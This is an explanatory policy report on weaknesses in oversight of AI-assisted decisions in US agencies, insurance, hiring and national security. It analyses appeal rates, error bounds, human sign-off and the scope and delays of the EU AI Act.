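The FBI's facial recognition system returns a ranked list of possible matches for a face. FBI policy treats these as investigative leads, which are not enough to justify an arrest. Someone who faces charges can challenge the evidence in court, but if agents investigate a person because of a false match and then drop the matter, that person will probably never find out. Biometric Update reports that investigations have linked facial recognition errors to wrongful arrests, so officers sometimes treat a match as more than a lead.

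Agencies can use the "principal basis" test to keep such tools out of the high-impact category. ICE uses ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, to extract information from records such as warrants. Homeland Security decided that ELITE was not high-impact because it only produces addresses and is not a principal basis for any significant decision. But if an address is out of date, agents may go to the wrong family's home. In January 2026 the department had 46 active AI uses that were presumed to be high-impact under OMB's rules but that officials had decided were not.

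The Biden administration's rules had covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years and found that most of the riskier ones kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and in more than half of those cases they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That seems a better test, particularly when a person formally makes the decision but software determines which people she reviews.

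### Sixteen appeal processes

AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established appeal process, but agencies left the question blank for 317 of them. Of the 128 uses with an answer, agencies listed 78 as in progress and 34 as not applicable, so the 16 make up one in eight.

Some of the blanks are legitimate, because the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required an answer only for fully deployed high-impact uses, not for pilots or systems in development. But that can't explain all of them, since Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

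Veterans Affairs left most of the blanks. AI Analytics lists individual answers for the 115 high-impact uses for which an agency had named the supplier. None of the 115 is from Veterans Affairs, and they account for 96 of the 128 answers about appeals. Even if the other 32 answers all came from Veterans Affairs, it left the appeals question blank for at least 183 of its 215 entries. FedScoop notes that the department had published more about its safeguards the year before. An agency can evidently have strong duties to explain its decisions to individuals and still tell the public little about its AI.

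The same list allows a comparison of three other agencies:

| Agency | Established | In progress | Not applicable or barred by law | Blank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Homeland Security | 10 | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| Justice | 0 | 51 | 0 | 6 |
| Social Security | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Homeland Security reported most of the established appeal processes, which is surprising if the claim is true. The Justice Department left the answer blank for six uses, all of them pilots. It answered "in progress" for every deployed use on the list, from the US Marshals' facial recognition to a program that reads text aloud for accessibility. The text-reading program needs no appeal process, so "in progress" looks like a default answer.

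Homeland Security's answers about appeals vary more, but not always for a clear reason. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said an appeal process was not applicable to the app, while ICE said it was working on one. At Social Security, "not applicable" may partly mean that people can already appeal the agency's final decision on their benefits. OMB lets agencies extend existing appeals to cover AI.

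### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using them. The rules exempt small, short pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards. As the deadline approached, the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of its nine high-impact uses, according to an outside analysis that Biometric Update cites. OMB's combined file, last updated on 14 April, still showed 78 appeal processes in progress. Some agencies may have finished the work without correcting their entries, so the public could not tell from the file whether they had complied.

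Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had by then filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. It did not explain what had protected people between April and July. It had also changed several entries in ways that reduced what it had to report:

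- CBP downgraded a tool that travellers use to verify their identity. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had already described, including what had been one of the 16 established appeal processes.
- ICE moved a licence plate tracker back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending.

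The department gave no public reason for retiring the Hurricane Score. The tool might have failed a test, fallen out of use or been replaced by something similar. Retiring a risky tool may be what the rules should achieve, but the public cannot tell whether that happened here.

The July update also revealed that ICE had been using a real-time translation tool since June 2025. The January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed, so the public could have known that it existed but not that ICE was using it in immigration interviews. A mistranslated date can make an honest account look inconsistent, and the person being interviewed may not know enough English to notice the error. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop, praised the new entry for naming the supplier, the risks and the steps to reduce them, but said that ICE had hidden the tool from the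 public, intentionally or not.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, studies AI in agencies that disclose far less than ICE. In *The Double Black Box*, published by Just Security, she describes national security as a black box because officials classify their decisions and outsiders struggle to oversee them. When such an agency uses a technically opaque AI model, the result is what she calls a double black box.

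One of Deeks's examples is the Defense Department's use of AI to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, potential targets. Suppose the software picks out the wrong vehicle. A member of Congress with security clearance might see the report but not know how to test the model, while a scientist who could test it might not have clearance. Deeks worries that this makes it harder to establish whether a decision was legal and sound, who was responsible and what justified it. An official might also be unable to explain a decision even to herself.

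Deeks thinks agencies will use AI with or without secrecy, because of pressures such as the need to respond to cyberattacks faster than people can. Her argument is about what happens to oversight once they do, and she doesn't say that secrecy makes them adopt AI sooner.

### Who can still check it

Congress and the courts are the main outside checks on secret decisions, but both tend to act late. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks explained that Congress relies on information from the executive, while courts must wait for someone to bring a case, and then they defer heavily to the government. Inside the government, she looks to agency lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers as checks. She also hopes for some help from foreign allies, states and cities, and technology companies, which sometimes know about secret programmes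 and have something the government needs.

Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law, modelled on the covert action statute, requiring the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security. She also suggests a joint congressional committee with permanent expert staff. She is sceptical of international agreements because they would be hard to enforce.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, agrees with Deeks's diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. Laws that require the executive to notify Congress are designed for separate events, such as a covert operation, whereas a military AI system may produce results continuously. Congress would have to decide which results it wanted to be told about. Deeks also expects the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to ask about a system's training data and error rates.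 Patel thinks it might not, and points out that one large programme, which targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024, does not need a separate court order for each person.

Patel is most sceptical about technology companies, which want government contracts and often oppose regulation. Government Executive reports that Anthropic has since refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to drop the company's products. So a supplier can refuse, and in this case the public found out about the dispute. But the government can buy from a competitor, and the next company will know that it may lose federal business if it refuses.

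Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI in national security. Patel warns that the resulting disclosures could be boilerplate. The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate".

### What the inventory leaves out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Other agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system, and can withhold details of other uses if a disclosure exemption applies. According to Brookings, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, which the public could not have learned from the inventory. The EU's AI Act also excludes national security.

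Counts of AI systems are therefore least complete for the agencies with the least duty to explain their decisions. The missing data doesn't support the claim, because an agency that publishes nothing may have hundreds of systems or very few.

The government could release more without giving away secrets. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to compile annual inventories of high-impact national security AI, but it did not require them to publish anything. Patel suggests unclassified summaries, and notes that the government has already released redacted surveillance court opinions about programmes it had long kept hidden. OMB's rules offer a simpler model. When an agency waives a safeguard for a use it withholds from the public, it must still publish the number of such uses and how many safeguards it waived for each. An intelligence agency could likewise publish how many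 high-impact systems it runs, how many it ran the year before, and how many an independent reviewer has tested.

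## Where oversight of AI decisions is likely to be weakest

Intelligence agencies publish so little that outsiders can't tell how fast they are adopting AI, but the same secrecy makes it fairly certain that outsiders will miss most of the AI's mistakes.

Suppose an employer and a bank start using equally accurate software on the same day, and each system wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants in its first year. The bank must give reasons, so a woman whose letter mentions "payment history" can check her credit file and find a debt that belongs to someone else. The employer's applicants get a form letter that gives no reason, so they have nothing to check.

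### What reversal rates can prove

According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage's prior authorisation denials in 2024, and nobody reconsidered the rest. Of those appeals, 80.7 per cent succeeded at least partly.

If the people who decided the appeals were always right, at least 93 of the 1,000 denials (9.3 per cent) were wrong and at least 22 were right. The other 885 could all have been right or all have been wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 per cent.

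If a is the share of denials that people appeal and r is the reversal rate, then

a × r ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − a, or 88.5 percentage points here. It doesn't depend on the reversal rate, so only more appeals, or some other kind of review, can narrow it. For an institution that hears no appeals, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, even though the institution can truthfully report that none of its decisions has been reversed on appeal.

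KFF also gives appeal figures for three kinds of service in traditional Medicare in 2022. The last two columns apply the formula to them:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-emergency ambulances | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% | 94.9% |
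| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

Medicare's reversal rate is highest for equipment, which may mean that its decisions about equipment are its worst. But that rate is based on 1.5 per cent of equipment denials, so of the three rates it is the least informative about the remaining denials.

The range assumes that appeals are always decided correctly, which is optimistic. If one in ten of the successful Medicare Advantage appeals should have failed, the lower end would fall from 9.3 to 8.4 per cent. It is also unclear whether a denial was "wrong" when the appeal succeeds only because the doctor has supplied a missing document. The patient should have had the treatment, but the first reviewer could not have known that.

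The 885 unappealed denials may contain a smaller share of mistakes than the 115 that people appealed, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. But other things keep people with strong cases from appealing. Lyons and colleagues list cost, lack of time and ignorance of one's rights as barriers to going to court. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Many had trouble, for instance because the platform gave no instructions or never replied.

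Appeal rates also vary too much between insurers to be a simple measure of bad decisions. People appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser and 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its rate may be low because doctors settle disagreements informally, or because they are reluctant to challenge the organisation they work with.

A random sample of denials avoids this problem, so the inspector general's 2022 finding that more than one Medicare Advantage denial in ten was for care that apparently met the rules is better evidence than any reversal rate. If 12 per cent of denials in 2024 were wrong, for example, the error rate would be only about 3 per cent among unappealed denials, compared with 81 per cent among appealed ones. A gap that large would suggest that many appeals succeed because of new documents. Reopening 400 randomly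 chosen unappealed denials would narrow the 88.5-point range to about 9 points. The 30 per cent reversal rate for content moderation has the same weakness, which random sampling would also address.

### Human sign-off as a substitute for appeals

A reviewer who signs off on AI decisions sees every case, including those of people who would never appeal. If only 11.5 per cent of wrongly refused people appealed, a reviewer who caught 12.5 per cent of wrong refusals would correct more of them than a flawless appeals process would. Sign-off could therefore in principle replace appeals, if reviewers catch enough mistakes.

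*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers in a setting where nobody else is likely to notice an error. When a person doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a court can rule for the creditor without hearing the other side, though someone should check the creditor's paperwork first. Averaged across seven checks, an AI tool was right 94 per cent of the time, people working alone 88 per cent, and people who could see the tool's recommendations 93 per cent.

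The tool cut the reviewers' errors by more than a third. Human sign-off is supposed to improve on the tool's answers, but the assisted reviewers beat the tool on only one check, whether the creditor's request matched its original complaint. They also tended to accept some of the tool's mistakes where people working alone got the answer right, though the differences were small. A court could measure how much independent judgment it was losing by having reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the AI's answer.

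*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, describes a similar result from a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. People who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm.

Evidence on real judges is more mixed. In one study that *Man and machine* describes, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while several other studies found that people often overrode the AI. The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges would have made the same decisions without the tool. Some overrides may reflect racial bias rather than correct the tool's mistakes, since one study found that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Another study found that some of its 62 judges did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered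 in the additional information they had. The research is also weak overall. One review rated more than half of the studies it covered as being at serious risk of bias.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions under which sign-off is more likely to work. Reviewers should know that they may overrule the system, train on its known errors, and see its confidence level and limits when they decide. Overruling it should not hurt their careers, as it might if managers judge them by how many cases they finish. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal may well have known that they could disagree with the software, but that was too little time to find grounds for disagreeing.

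The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. This is a problem for proposals to replace appeals with human sign-off. A moderator whose decisions are sometimes appealed has a reason to look carefully, while a recruiter who approves a rejection will almost never hear that it was a mistake. Sign-off is therefore probably least effective in institutions without appeals, which would have to depend on it most.

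A reviewer also usually works from the same file as the software, whereas an appeal lets the affected person add what is missing from it. Sign-off takes place inside the institution, but Busuioc describes accountability as a process in which an outside forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, gets information, hears an explanation and can impose consequences. Such a forum can't assess a manager's approval in an internal system unless someone publishes how often reviewers disagree with the AI and what happens when they do.

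### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight, records and explanations for many of these decisions. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, and the EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists the purposes that can make a system high-risk:

| Domain | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and arbitration | Helping to research facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Scheduling and similar office work |
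| Content moderation | Nothing | All of it |
| Credit | Scoring people's creditworthiness | Fraud detection; loans to companies |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover | Car and home cover; private insurers' claims decisions |
| Hiring | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Very little |
| Visas and asylum | Assessing risks and helping to examine applications | Checking travel documents |
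| Policing | Several uses, such as profiling suspects and judging evidence | Uses outside the listed purposes |
| National security | Nothing | All of it |

The list covers hiring most completely, even though employers have traditionally owed applicants almost no explanation. It includes targeted job adverts but not targeted credit card adverts, so it does not cover a bank's decision about whom to invite to apply.

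The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that a public health service uses to decide who is eligible for care, but for private health insurance it covers only risk assessment and pricing. A European case like the UnitedHealth dispute over software and refused nursing care might therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The list also omits content moderation, but this matters less because the Digital Services Act covers it.

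The Act's exclusion for national security is broad. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the text, the Act doesn't apply to AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses it, so the exclusion can cover a private contractor as well as a spy agency. Because of the word "exclusively", a tool that ordinary police also use should still fall under the Act. But Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An agency that wants less oversight therefore has a reason to describe its work as national security.

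A supplier whose system is on the list can still treat it as exempt if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, much as US agencies can decide that a tool is not the "principal basis" for a decision. The supplier must write down its assessment and register the system, and regulators can ask to see the assessment.

#### The right to an explanation

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk guide, sets out a right that American job applicants lack. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

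The person affected by a decision has to ask about the AI system, so she first has to know that one was used. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires organisations to tell people when they use high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement.

It is less clear how much the AI must contribute before the right applies. Article 86 refers to decisions taken "on the basis of" the AI's output, but *Recital 171* (Mishcon de Reya), part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. An employer could argue that an AI ranking was only one of several things its recruiter considered. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations to include the specific data and how the system used them to reach the result. That would be far more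 useful than a statement that "AI assisted our team". Even a full explanation doesn't entitle the person to a new decision.

Some protection would come before the decision, because public authorities, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or insurance pricing, must first assess its effects on fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a note on the Act. That group does not include private employers.

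#### The delay

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that several countries had yet to appoint their regulators, although the deadline was in August 2025.

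It is unclear whether people already have the right to an explanation. The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and the Act as a whole began to apply in August 2026, so people arguably have it already. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until a court settles this, people are safer relying on data protection law, which mainly covers decisions that software makes on its own.

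The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a system is already on the market by the new date, the Act will apply to its suppliers and users only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold before that date also covers later units of the same model. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without taking on these duties. Read literally, the exemption also removes the right to an explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies rarely leave AI software unchanged for long, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on what regulators count as a significant change.

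### The domains compared

The table below ranks the domains from weakest oversight to strongest. It describes US practice, except for content moderation, where it describes the EU.

| Domain | Do people know AI was used? | Do they get the real reasons? | Can they appeal? | Does anyone outside see error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National security | No | Rarely | Rarely | No public figures |
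| 2. Hiring | Rarely | No | No | No: New York's audits compare selection rates, not errors |
| 3. Visas | Rarely | Partly: often the legal ground without the evidence | No, but they can reapply | No |
| 4. Arbitration | Yes with the AAA's tool, otherwise often not | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| 5. Car and home insurance prices | Rarely | Partly | No | Partly: states see rates, not errors |
| 6. Credit | Rarely | Yes, though often vaguely | No federal right | Partly: examiners can test models |
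| 7. Health insurance refusals | Rarely | Usually | Yes | Partly: reversal rates, but none for AI |
| 8. Content moderation (EU) | Yes | Yes, though often vaguely | Yes, inside and outside the platform | Partly: reversal rates and platforms' own tests |
| 9. Courts | Not always | Usually | Yes | Partly: appeal rulings are public |

This ranking is a judgement, and someone who cared more about appeals than reasons would rank credit higher. Hiring scores no better than national security on these four questions, but national security comes first because people may not know that anyone made a decision about them, while a rejected applicant knows she didn't get the job and can sue if she suspects discrimination. Courts come last because appeal courts can still correct their rulings, even though judges can use AI without disclosing it.

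The table ranks areas by how weak oversight is likely to be, not by how much they use AI or how often it makes mistakes. Visa decisions rank high, for example, though no public evidence shows that AI makes them. Hiring combines very weak oversight with fairly wide use of AI, so it probably already has the most undetected errors. Colorado's right to a human review, which starts in January 2027, should improve oversight of hiring there.

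Nearly every entry in the first column is also weak. A patient who doesn't know that software recommended a refusal can still appeal it, but she won't think to ask whether the software misread her file. Nor can anyone count the refusals that involved such errors.

### Whether AI's records make it easier to check

Some people would expect automation to improve oversight even where it is weakest. A recruiter who reads 60 of 400 applications and stops leaves almost no record of why the others failed. Software can record a score for all 400, and an auditor can run them through the same model again. The AI Act requires organisations to keep any logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months.

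This argument is strong for scoring systems but much weaker when an official or arbitrator consults a chatbot and keeps no copy of the exchange. Veterans Affairs, for instance, could not identify which clinical notes AI had written. Six months may also be too short, since the people suing Workday are still arguing over job applications from years ago.

A complete log doesn't show which decisions were wrong. It may show that the software gave an applicant two points out of five, but not whether she would have been good at the job. To identify wrong decisions, an auditor would need a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested, and qualified people to decide them again without seeing the software's answer. The log should also record what the software recommended and what the person then did, or the auditor can't tell whether the mistake came from the software or the person.

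Different people would need different parts of these records. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure should vary with the audience, and they distinguish the people a system decides about, the public and the system's commercial competitors. An applicant needs her own data, the actual reasons for the decision and a notice that AI was involved. The public needs error rates. An auditor needs the model itself, which applicants and the public do not, and the power to get records from both the organisation and its software supplier. If the auditor lacks that power, each can send the auditor to the other, as happened with Workday and its customers.

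The AI Act will let equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights get an AI system's documents through the national regulator, which can demand them from the supplier or the user. In a country that hasn't appointed a regulator, they would have no regulator to ask, though they would keep any existing powers to demand information directly. Deeks warns that in national security, the people with a security clearance may not be able to test the model.

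Medicare may soon have modestly better records of insurers' decisions. KFF reports that the government is testing the collection of prior authorisation data by plan and by service, and expects to extend this to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Outsiders could then see which treatments insurers refuse most often. If insurers also had to mark the refusals that software had recommended, an inspector could check a random sample of them to estimate how many were wrong.
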